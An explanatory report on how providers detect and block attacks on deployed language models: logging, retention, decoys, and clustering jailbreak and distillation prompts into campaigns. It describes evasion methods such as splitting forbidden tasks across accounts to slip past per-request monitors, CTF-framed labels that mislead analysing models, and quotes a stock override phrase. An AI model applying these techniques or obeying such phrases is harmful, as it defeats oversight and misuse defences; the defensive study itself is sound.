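# Tracking and blocking attacks on deployed language models: logging, clustering, attribution and blocklists

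## What attack traffic is and how a deployed model is defended

A deployed language model is one that people outside the company running it can use. They send it text through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it returns text. Most users want help with code, homework or letters. A minority want, for example, instructions that the model should refuse to give, access that somebody else pays for, or the model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Attack traffic means the requests that this minority sends to misuse, subvert or copy the model, or to steal access to it.

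Training a model to refuse bad requests solves part of the problem. Staff and software handle the rest by monitoring incoming requests, working out which ones are related and blocking whoever is behind them. Much of this work predates language models. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) argues that the tools payment networks use against card fraud largely carry over to language models.

Both the provider, which runs the model, and the deployer, which builds a product on it, watch for attacks. A travel agency that puts a chat assistant on its booking page, for example, is a deployer.

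### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into the travel agency's chat window. The agency's software adds its own instructions, and perhaps the customer's booking, and sends the whole text to the provider as a prompt. The request includes an access key, a long secret string issued by the provider that shows which account to bill. It also has a network address, which here belongs to the agency's server, not the customer's phone.

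The provider's systems check the key and then pass the prompt to a guard classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers for harmfulness. If the score is low, the main model writes an answer. The provider may also score the answer before it goes back to the agency and on to the customer.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a documentation page for developers, describes a graded response to high scores. OpenAI may hold back the start of an answer while further checks run, and if the prompt fails them, the user sees no text. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A business whose traffic repeatedly reaches the high-risk range gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline (usually seven days), the whole business loses access to the model.

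### The kinds of attack traffic

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its makers trained it to refuse. Attempts usually leave a run of refusals, with the attacker rewording the same request after each one. A single odd prompt is weak evidence of an attack because, as Lee observes, a prompt that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or someone making the first probe of a jailbreak.

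In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file. These instructions are meant to override those of the user or the developer, so that the model acts for the attacker while appearing to act for the user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* gives the textbook wording, "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead". Evidence of the attack is in the document and in any later action by the model that neither the user nor the developer requested. Blocking the account that sent the request may block the victim.

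In a distillation attack, somebody collects a model's answers on a large scale and without permission, in order to train another model. The attacker wants the model's capabilities without the cost of developing them. Distillation itself is routine, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that laboratories often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic lists the signs of an attack as massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Attackers may also target the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which can hold information that the final answer leaves out.

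The victims of such copying are less obvious than those of the other kinds of attack. Google points out that it does not typically threaten average users, since their data and service stay intact. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises a wider concern that the copy may acquire the original's skills, such as finding software flaws, without the safeguards that limit their use.

People who steal access keys want to use or resell computing that someone else pays for. Security firms call this LLMjacking, and Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes the resale of hijacked access through a marketplace on Telegram and Discord. The clearest sign is a bill for usage that the key's owner did not run up. Here too the account holder is a victim, but the owner can end the misuse by revoking the key and getting a new one.

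Scanning comes before an attack. Many organisations run models on their own servers, and scanners look for the ones that anyone on the internet can reach. According to Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*, they check whether a server is responding and which models it runs. They send short repeated prompts ("hi", "ping", "who are you") and requests for the server's list of models. Some look for badly configured proxy servers that would give them free use of commercial models. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* records scanners that sent deliberately bland test questions, including one about the number of states in the United States, probably to identify the model without setting off an alarm.

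Zenity Labs and GreyNoise gathered their evidence with decoy endpoints, which are fake model services set up to record attackers. A decoy has no real customers, so almost everything it receives is suspect, but the sender's purpose can still be unclear. GreyNoise judged that one of the campaigns it recorded was probably run by security researchers or bounty hunters.

Lee, who works through the defences of an imaginary provider, also lists attempts to exhaust a service's capacity, fleets of fake accounts, the extraction of private data, and the use of a model's tools to launch attacks. The classification matters in practice because different staff handle different cases. At Lee's imaginary company, distillation goes to the legal and policy team, jailbreaks to trust and safety, and stolen keys to security.

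### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

A provider sees every prompt from every account, along with the account's network, payment and device data. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes providers as turning to that data first when they try to link accounts. A careful attacker can remove those links by using different cards and addresses for each account, which leaves the provider with only the prompts to link them.

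The provider knows much less about individual users when they reach the model through a deployer. Ten thousand customers of the travel agency may share one access key and one server address, so they look like a single very busy client to the provider. If one of them attempts jailbreaks, the provider can warn the agency or cut it off, but it cannot tell which customer was responsible. OpenAI partly solves this with a safety identifier, a stable code that the deployer attaches to each end user's requests. The deployer makes the code by hashing an email address or user name, which scrambles it so that the same input always yields the same code but the code does not show the original text. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

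The deployer knows the customer. It can require a log-in, a credit card or an identity document, and it can restrict what people type, all of which OpenAI suggests. It also knows what its product is for. A long series of university chemistry questions would look strange to a travel agency, but much less so to a provider that serves every trade. The deployer also knows which documents it put into the prompt, where an injected instruction would be.

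A deployer cannot see the traffic other deployers receive, so an operator who opens two accounts at each of twenty deployers is hard for any one of them to notice. Some operators also buy access through a proxy network, a service that hides who sent requests by passing them through many accounts or addresses. Anthropic describes proxy networks that spread their traffic across its own interface and third-party cloud platforms, and one that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

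An organisation that runs a model on its own server is both provider and deployer, so in principle it can see everything, though it may see very little. Zenity Labs notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models, has no built-in authentication by default. Without a log-in or key, the organisation has no account to record, only an IP address and a prompt.

### Judging a request, an account or a campaign

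A guard classifier normally judges one conversation at a time. Suppose it refuses anything that scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker splits a forbidden task into twelve pieces that score 0.3 each, then sends each piece from a different account. All twelve get answers. The provider could lower the threshold below 0.3, but it would then also refuse every ordinary request that scores that high, and there are probably a great many. The evidence of the attack is in how the pieces fit together, so no single piece contains it, and a better classifier of the same design would still judge each piece separately. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calls such monitors structurally blind for this reason.

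Attack traffic can also consist of requests that are each allowed. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, are evidence of distillation.

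Judging a longer stretch of one user's behaviour helps with some attacks. Lee uses the session as the unit because it can show patterns that a single request can't, such as accumulating refusals or gaps between requests that are too regular for a human typist. Whole accounts show slower patterns, such as daily volume. But an operator with enough accounts can keep each one within the normal range. The evidence then exists only across the campaign, meaning a set of requests, often from many accounts, that serve one operator's aim.

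To judge a campaign, a defender needs a stateful monitor, which evaluates each request together with stored evidence from earlier ones. Brown and colleagues built one that starts by giving each new request an ordinary suspicion score. It then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The monitor adds the request to the nearest existing cluster or, if none is near enough, starts a new one. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads that material together and judges whether it forms one attack. Most requests never reach this last step, which uses the most compute.

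A monitor that looks for coordination will also find honest people who act in groups. Khilar mentions hundreds of students working on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Similarity is a reason to look at a group of accounts, but it does not show that anyone in the group has done wrong.

### The defensive loop

The work of a defence team runs in a loop of eight steps.

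1. Record each request, with the account, key, address and time that belong to it.
2. Score it for signs of harm.
3. Group it with related requests and accounts.
4. Display the groups so that an analyst can read them.
5. Attribute the campaign, which means judging, with a stated confidence, which operator is behind it.
6. Block it, usually by adding its indicators to a blocklist. An indicator is an observable trace of an attack, such as a phrase, an address, an account or a payment card. The blocklist stores indicators, and the system refuses, slows or sends for review any request that matches one.
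7. Update the list as indicators go stale or turn out to be wrong.
8. Watch what the attacker does next, and record that.

An invented campaign illustrates the loop. An operator wants to train a small chess tutor on a large model's explanations, which the provider's terms forbid. The operator opens 40 accounts and writes one template, which asks the model to explain the best move in a given position as a patient coach would. Each account sends the template about 50 times a day with different positions, adding 2,000 entries a day to the provider's log. The guard classifier scores them all near zero because chess is harmless. But their embeddings form one tight cluster, which the analyst sees as a single line listing one template, 40 accounts, sign-up dates within the same three days, and six payment cards. A chess school might produce something similar, so the analyst checks what else the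 accounts ask about and finds that they ask about nothing else. She records high confidence that one operator controls all 40 accounts, but low confidence that it is a particular start-up with an upcoming chess product. The provider suspends the accounts and adds the template and the six cards to its blocklist. A week later, an amateur player complains that the model refused a prompt very similar to the template, so the analyst narrows that entry. Meanwhile, fifteen new accounts have begun to request bedtime stories in which a knight explains chess positions.

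Two measures describe how well any step of the loop does its job. Recall is the share of attacks that the defence catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

recall = attacks caught ÷ all attacks

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Because attacks are rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Lee makes the deliberately cautious assumption that one in 10,000 requests is malicious. At that rate, a million requests would include 100 attacks. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to an attack.

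Both measures also depend on what counts as a case. Brown and colleagues treat a campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. By that rule, a monitor could catch every campaign and still let through most of the harmful requests in each, so they also measure how many turns the attacker gets before the first flag. They count false positives by conversation, while Khilar counts them by week and aims for a test that raises an alarm in at most 1% of the weeks without a campaign. A 1% false positive rate per conversation is not comparable to a 1% rate per week.

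Neither measure stays fixed once the attacker notices the defence. An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing what the defence does, and can learn from every refusal, error message or suspension. The simplest adaptation is to replace each banned account with a new one, as in the proxy networks that Anthropic describes. Lee simulated campaigns that adapt in subtler ways. The distillation accounts begin with innocent traffic. When the provider suspends some of them, a skilled operator shares their work among the remaining accounts but at most triples each one's load, since a sudden jump in activity would give it away. The simulated provider acts against single accounts within milliseconds to a day, and revises its thresholds and retrains its detectors over weeks or months.

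## What to log, and how long to keep it

The analyst who uncovered the chess campaign relied on sign-up dates, payment cards and the text of the prompts. If the provider had stored only a daily count of requests, she would have seen 40 unremarkable customers. A defence team has to decide what to log before it knows what it will need, because it can't recover request data it didn't save at the time.

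### The fields of a log record

The table shows one invented log entry from the chess campaign and how later steps use each field.

| Field | Invented value | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:12:07 UTC | Grouping: accounts that work the same hours or at machine-like intervals |
| Account | A-0017 | Grouping and blocking; leads to the sign-up date |
| Access key | Fingerprint 4f2c | Blocking: the provider can revoke a stolen key and leave the account open |
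| Session | S-88213 | Scoring: puts a run of refusals or a split-up task back in order |
| Network address | 203.0.113.24 | Grouping, attribution and the blocklist |
| Client software | A Python script, version 2.1 | Grouping: accounts that run the same tool |
| Payment reference | Card code P-3 | Grouping and attribution |
| Prompt | A request to explain the best move in a given position as a patient coach would | Scoring, grouping and display |
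| Answer | Four paragraphs about a knight move | Scoring; measures what the operator obtained |
| Tool calls | None | Scoring: actions that nobody asked for |
| Classifier score and version | 0.02, version 7 | Setting thresholds |
| Action taken | Answered in full | Updating the blocklist and following the attacker's reaction |

The key field holds a fingerprint that lets staff recognise a key but not use it, so a thief who steals the log gains no working keys. The payment field holds a code from the payment company in place of the card details. The code stays the same for each card, which is enough to show that 40 accounts share six cards.

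The classifier's version and the action taken on each request are easy to leave out of a log. If the provider replaces version 7 with version 8 and the share of requests scoring above 0.8 doubles overnight, an analyst who cannot see the version may mistake the new software for a wave of attacks. Without a record of the action taken, nobody can tell later whether an attacker reworded a prompt because of a refusal, an error message or a slow reply.

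For prompt injection, the record also has to show where each part of the prompt came from. Otherwise the travel agency's log might contain an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions without showing whether it came from the customer or a hotel's web page.

### What standard logging tools record

Ready-made tools cover only part of this list. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the data that programs record as they run. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation type and the provider's name for every model call. Software must add a conversation identifier if it has one. Prompts, answers and tool call details are opt-in because they are often sensitive and bulky.

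For production systems with those problems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the log entry. Analysts on a defence team can then study times and volumes across every account, and open the text only when they have grounds to.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a field list from November 2026, has entries for conversations, messages and tool calls, but none for an account, an access key or a payment card. A deployer who wants to trace abuse has to add those fields. The field names may change, since OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository that TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes as still in development. One possible template for the safety fields is Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, which includes a risk category, a severity, a score, a policy version and the decision taken.

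Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fuller logging in Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies. According to *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry includes the time, account, model, caller's identity, token counts (a measure of text length), and the full request and answer. AWS stores anything above 100 kilobytes as a separate file. The entry has no field for the network address, client software or a safety score, so the deployer must get those from other logs.

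AWS leaves this logging off by default. A deployer who never turned it on and then has a key stolen may face a large bill with no record of what the thief asked for. Even when it is on, the logging captures calls through only one of Bedrock's endpoints. It currently doesn't record calls through a second endpoint that runs the same APIs, so a deployer who assumes the log is complete could miss an attack there.

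### Telling users apart behind one key

A provider can tell apart the users behind a deployer's API key only if the deployer labels them, for instance with the hashed codes that OpenAI calls safety identifiers. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests using a session ID. OpenAI does not carry the code over between sessions or APIs, so the deployer has to send the same one each time. The deployer also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which would give them new codes.

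OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, warns customers that if they don't label their users, a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account.

Hashing protects users' privacy, but it also removes clues. An analyst would notice if knight01, knight02 and knight03 all signed up from the same email domain on the same morning, but their hashes would look unrelated. Someone who uses two deployers may also have two different hashes, because one deployer hashes an email address and the other an internal customer number. The provider then can't link the two hashes.

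A hash doesn't make anyone anonymous either. Somebody with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the deployer mixed in a secret value first. The provider also has to trust the deployer's labels, because a dishonest deployer could send a new label with every request and make one operator look like thousands of customers.

### Current retention rules

If a provider deletes prompts and answers immediately, it can still keep a record of who sent how much and when, and any scores it calculated at the time. That may be enough to notice a stolen key whose usage suddenly jumps. It would not have been enough in the chess campaign, where the scores were near zero and the shared template was central to the case. Without the text, staff also can't run an improved classifier on past conversations or check a customer's complaint that a block was a mistake. Keeping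 privacy-preserving summaries of conversations is a compromise that loses some detail.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a default retention period of 30 days for business customers who use their models through an API. They differ more on flagged traffic. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives fixed maximum periods for keeping it.

| Traffic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
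| Ordinary | Keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days |
| Flagged | May keep logs longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Keeps text for up to 2 years and classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Zero retention | Leaves prompts and answers out of abuse logs, for approved customers | Available by agreement, with limits for the strongest models |

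Anthropic keeps classifier scores longer than text, so in the fifth year it may know that a classifier once flagged an account but have no way to check whether the classifier was right.

Zero retention has exceptions. If a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. Some features, such as stored conversations, keep content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models after written notice. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted logs that people can read only if the law requires it. OpenAI may instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate severe risks.

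For its most capable models, Anthropic made 30 days the minimum retention period instead of the maximum. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models as of November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, and applies the rule even to customers who use them through another company's cloud. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, but may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training.

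The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits logging and retention but sets no fixed retention period. A company needs a lawful ground for keeping personal data, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Under the regulation's preamble, network security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Hashed identifiers are still personal data for a company that can reasonably link them back to people.

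Keeping prompts is harder to justify than keeping most security logs, because people type in details of their illnesses, beliefs and sex lives. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, and a legitimate interest in security is not enough on its own to permit processing it. A provider cannot easily separate these prompts from the rest without processing them.

### The dispute over longer retention

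Anthropic argues for keeping logs because some attacks can be seen only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of customers' credentials, which is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

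The same reasoning supports keeping logs for more than 30 days. If an attacker splits a forbidden task into twelve harmless-looking pieces and sends one a week, the task takes eleven weeks, and a 30-day log never holds more than five pieces at once. However, Anthropic's two pages give no count of campaigns that a 30-day log caught and a shorter one would have missed, so the choice of 30 days may be based as much on custom as on measurement.

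One argument against storing prompts is that they can contain customers' contracts, patient notes and unreleased code, which thieves may try to steal and courts can demand. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic's retention requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use.

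Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but the regulation protects information about people and covers trade secrets only if they contain such information. Contracts and professional secrecy may be the bigger obstacle for banks and law firms. The headline is also overstated, since Anthropic's 30-day minimum remained the default in November and the temporary exemption covers only the Fable models.

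Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose to leave the logs with the customer. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a moving window of that traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also uses automated systems to look for patterns across requests, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. OpenAI's staff do not see the text unless the customer shares it.

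This works best when an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer then wants the misuse to stop. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the provider's staff cannot read the evidence. If a campaign runs through several customers, each holds part of the record, and neither company's announcement explains how its systems would combine the parts. The risk is reduced because only approved customers get zero retention, so an operator with 40 new accounts would normally remain under the ordinary retention rules.

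### Decoy endpoints as a second source of logs

Attack patterns are easier to see in a decoy's log than in a provider's own, where legitimate requests far outnumber attacks. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns among them.

In the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to researchers or bounty hunters, the senders tried to make a server connect to an address they controlled, which would show that the server was vulnerable. The attempts came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them shared one fingerprint, a code computed from the way a program arranges its web requests. GreyNoise therefore concluded that they used the same automated tool, which would not have been apparent from the addresses alone.

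The larger campaign began on 28 December 2025. Over eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, testing at least 73 model endpoints in search of misconfigured proxy servers. Those sessions were 88% of everything the decoys recorded in four months, so the headline figure mostly reflects activity from two addresses. GreyNoise judged that a professional was building a list of targets, because both addresses had already been used to try to exploit more than 200 other software flaws.

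The most common test prompt was "hi", which appeared 32,716 times. It contains nothing for a guard classifier to flag, and adding it to a blocklist would block many ordinary conversations. GreyNoise instead advises defenders to watch for rapid requests to many models. The campaign attributed to researchers began in October, but GreyNoise could not have published its results before January. A company that then searched a 30-day log for the listed addresses would have missed any visit from the autumn.

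Sysdig's threat research team found clues in fields that few people read. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks in which the client software's name included "ctf" and the catalogue number of the targeted flaw. CTF stands for capture the flag, a legal contest in which players break into practice systems. Similar labels appeared in passwords, access key names and the session names of hijacked cloud accounts, across ten network addresses.

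Clark thinks the attackers asked a coding assistant to write the attack and claimed it was for a contest or research. The assistant named everything after the request, and the attackers used the result unchanged. A person writing such a tool would have little reason to put a different flaw number in each client name, and even less reason to label a password.

Two operators whom Sysdig tracks separately sent identical client names to the same target. They may have shared a tool, but Clark thinks it more likely that each had prompted a model in the same way. This is an inference, because Clark could not see the attackers' prompts.

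Every decoy records the finished attack but misses the conversation that produced it, which took place on somebody else's model. Decoys also attract mainly people who scan the open internet. They helped researchers trace the Bizarre Bazaar operation, which resold access to hijacked models, but they would not have recorded the chess campaign, whose operator signed up and paid. Researchers can't calculate recall from a decoy's log because they don't know how many attackers the decoy missed.

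### Hostile text in the logs

Attack logs are full of text written to manipulate language models, and defence teams increasingly use language models to read logs. According to Clark, the contest labels led models analysing the traffic to treat it as harmless. Clark argues that the labels did not affect how Sysdig classified the traffic, but an attacker who learns that they mislead other defenders' models has a reason to keep them. This complicates the claim that the labels exist mainly to fool the attacker's own assistant.

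Hostile text can appear in fields that look purely technical. For example, AWS fills in the caller's identity automatically, but that identity can include a session name chosen by the caller, and one attacker in Clark's data chose "cve-scan". Clark recommends sanitising such fields, along with client names, key names and passwords, before passing them to a model. Defenders should also tell the model to treat contest or research labels as a sign of malice.

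Sanitising cannot solve the problem for the prompt field, because the hostile text there is the evidence. The defender can clearly mark this text as data when passing it to the model and tell the model not to obey anything inside it. This helps, but prompt injections are designed to defeat such instructions.

It is safer to limit what a deceived model can do. The model that summarises logs should have no tools, be unable to change the blocklist, and choose its verdict from a short fixed list. Ordinary software can count the accounts, payment cards, requests and refusals from the structured fields and show the counts beside the summary. If an injected sentence then causes the model to report that 40 accounts belong to a school club, the analyst can still see that those accounts use six cards and send 2,000 requests a day.

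## Grouping prompts into attack campaigns

Even a complete log lists requests one at a time. To find the chess campaign, the provider's software has to recognise 2,000 of the day's requests as versions of one prompt, which requires a measure of similarity. A strict measure misses prompts that the operator has reworded, but loosening it adds requests from honest users who want the same thing.

In an invented example, a provider receives five prompts without knowing that one operator sent the first four and an honest player sent the last.

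| Name | Sender | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Operator | Explain the best move in this position as a patient coach would. |
| Comma | Operator | Explain the best move in this position, as a patient coach would. |
| Synonyms | Operator | Explain the strongest move in this position as a kind coach would. |
| Reworded | Operator | You teach beginners. What should White play here, and why? |
| Amateur | Honest player | I'm new to chess. What should I play here? |

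### Exact and near-duplicate hashes

The method that needs the least computation runs every prompt through a cryptographic hash, the kind of function that produces safety identifiers. Identical prompts get identical codes, so software can count repeats by sorting the codes. But changing a single bit of the input breaks the match, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) notes, so Original and Comma get unrelated codes. Removing punctuation before hashing would give those two the same code, but Synonyms would still get a different one.

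Exact matching still removes many records. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public collections of prompt injections and cut 868,374 records to 444,498 by removing exact duplicates. Most of the repeats came from two sources, one of which shrank from 321,888 records to 4,190. When a prompt combined a fixed template with a changing request, they compared only the template. Comparing only templates would also reduce the chess campaign's 2,000 daily prompts, each with a different position, to a single entry.

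Near-duplicate methods tolerate small edits. Many of them start from the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The items can be single words or short runs of words. Original and Synonyms have twelve words each and share ten, out of fourteen distinct words, so their similarity is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. Original and Reworded share no words, so their similarity is 0. Reworded and Amateur share four out of fifteen distinct words, which gives 0.27. By this measure, the operator's reworded prompt is closer to the honest player's question than to the operator's template.

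Computing the Jaccard similarity for every pair of prompts takes too long on a large log. MinHash, which *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses to find wiki articles written from a template, replaces each set of words with a short signature. The software hashes every word in the set with many different functions and keeps the smallest result from each. The share of positions at which two signatures agree approximates the Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions, Original and Synonyms would agree at about 71 positions.

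SimHash produces a single code and sets each bit by a vote across all the words, so changing a few words flips only a few bits. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) uses it to group tracking scripts on websites, and treats two scripts as similar if their 64-bit codes differ in eight bits or fewer. A related method, Nilsimsa, counts three-character sequences. It was originally meant to detect near-duplicate spam, according to *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025).

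A defender can also compare only the prompts that the model refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls high similarity among rejected prompts a strong indicator that someone is developing a jailbreak by trial and error. This method needs far less computing than comparing all traffic, and it leaves most honest users' prompts out of the comparison. But it would miss the chess campaign, since the model refused none of those requests.

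### Edit distance and families of jailbreaks

Edit distance compares two texts character by character. The usual version, the Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing the count by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

The software builds a graph in which every prompt is a point, and links two points if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A community detection algorithm then looks for sets of points with many links within the set and few to other points. Suppose Comma scores 0.98 against Original and Synonyms scores 0.83, while Reworded scores 0.25 against Original and 0.48 against Amateur. A threshold of 0.5 groups Original, Comma and Synonyms and leaves Reworded and Amateur ungrouped. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 to catch Reworded would link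 it to Amateur, the honest player's prompt, but not to Original.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method for the first systematic study of jailbreaks shared online. The team collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. The 1,405 jailbreaks among them form 986,310 possible pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 kept about 4,500 of these pairs (0.457%) as links.

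Shen and colleagues tried four community detection algorithms and compared them by modularity, which measures how far the share of links inside communities exceeds the share expected in a random network. The Louvain algorithm, which repeatedly moves points between communities as long as modularity rises, scored highest at 0.851 and found 131 communities. The other three found between 127 and 140, so the number of communities depended only moderately on the algorithm. The similarity threshold probably mattered more, and they set it by inspecting the distribution of similarities.

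About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared on two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared on seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing and varying jailbreaks that work and drop those that fail. Even the small communities lasted longer than 30 days on average, so a provider that keeps logs for only 30 days can't see the whole history of most communities unless it saves the groups separately.

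The early "Basic" community, built around a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character free of all rules, was active from January to October 2023. New communities usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its members asked each other not to post the prompts publicly. A defender who watches only public websites would learn of such prompts months late.

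These communities group prompts by their text, so one community can include many unrelated users. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, although 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. If a provider found the "Basic" prompt in 500 accounts, they might belong to 500 separate people who had copied it from the same Reddit thread. The provider would need other evidence, such as shared payment cards or matching sign-up dates, to call them one campaign.

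Edit distance works well on lightly reworded prompts. Shen and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of ChatGPT blocked most of the known jailbreaks, which suggested an undisclosed safeguard. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. Such a change would normally leave the edit similarity well above 0.5, so a graph based on edit similarity would still have placed the altered prompts in their old families. The practical limit of edit distance is the number of comparisons, because a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs.

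### Embeddings and the choice of threshold

Embeddings can help group prompts that share no words. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. The values here are invented.

| | Original | Comma | Synonyms | Reworded | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
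| Comma | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Synonyms | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Reworded | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Amateur | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1 |

Suppose the software links any two prompts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats all connected prompts as one group. At 0.90, the group contains Original, Comma and Synonyms but misses Reworded, so the operator's campaign looks smaller than it is. At 0.76, it contains all four of the operator's prompts and nothing else. At 0.70, it also includes the honest player's prompt, Amateur, which is close enough to Reworded but far from the other three. Long chains of such links can connect prompts that have almost nothing in common.

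Comparing each prompt with the average of a group reduces chaining. Amateur's average similarity to the operator's four prompts is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.70 would now exclude it. But the correct threshold depends on how much the operator varies the wording and on how many honest people ask about chess, and the provider knows neither in advance.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, measured how much better embeddings perform than near-duplicate hashes. They took real attack prompts and had a language model replace one to twenty words in each or paraphrase the whole text. They then tested how well SimHash and their own embedding-based method distinguished pairs of variants from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. They scored both methods by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of matches that are correct) and is 1 for a perfect result.

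The methods scored nearly the same when up to ten words were changed. With twenty words changed, SimHash scored 0.96 and the embedding method 0.99. On full paraphrases, they scored 0.77 and 0.94. The harmless pairs were made up of unrelated prompts, which made the test easier, and it had no equivalent of Amateur, an honest prompt that closely resembles an attacker's. All the prompts were in English, and Gill and colleagues warn that thresholds tuned on their data may not suit another organisation.

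Gill and colleagues' method also shrinks the embedding by keeping only the sign of each number. For privacy, it then randomly flips about one bit in eight, so that company divisions that may not share prompts can share the result. They searched 100,000 stored prompts for paraphrases of 968 known attacks. The compact codes took 0.38 seconds and ranked the right prompt first 79.2% of the time, compared with 14.52 seconds and 85.3% for full embeddings. The privacy step matters for logging too. Researchers have reconstructed text from ordinary embeddings, so a provider that deletes its prompts but keeps their embeddings hasn't fully deleted the prompts.

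Clustering algorithms group prompts by their embeddings without a link between every pair. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts and repeats until little changes. Every prompt ends up in a group, even if it resembles no other prompt. HDBSCAN groups the prompts in dense regions and leaves out the rest as noise. When Damianakis and Psounis ran it on 4,663 injection templates, it discarded between 7% and 81% of them, depending on how they computed the embeddings.

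They also found that embeddings group attacks more by topic and vocabulary than by technique. Telling the embedding model to represent a prompt's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic raised agreement between k-means clusters and technique labels from 0.36 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even then, templates from different collections that used identical techniques almost never shared a cluster. This is a serious weakness for studying techniques, but it may matter less for tracking an operator, whose habits of wording are part of the evidence.

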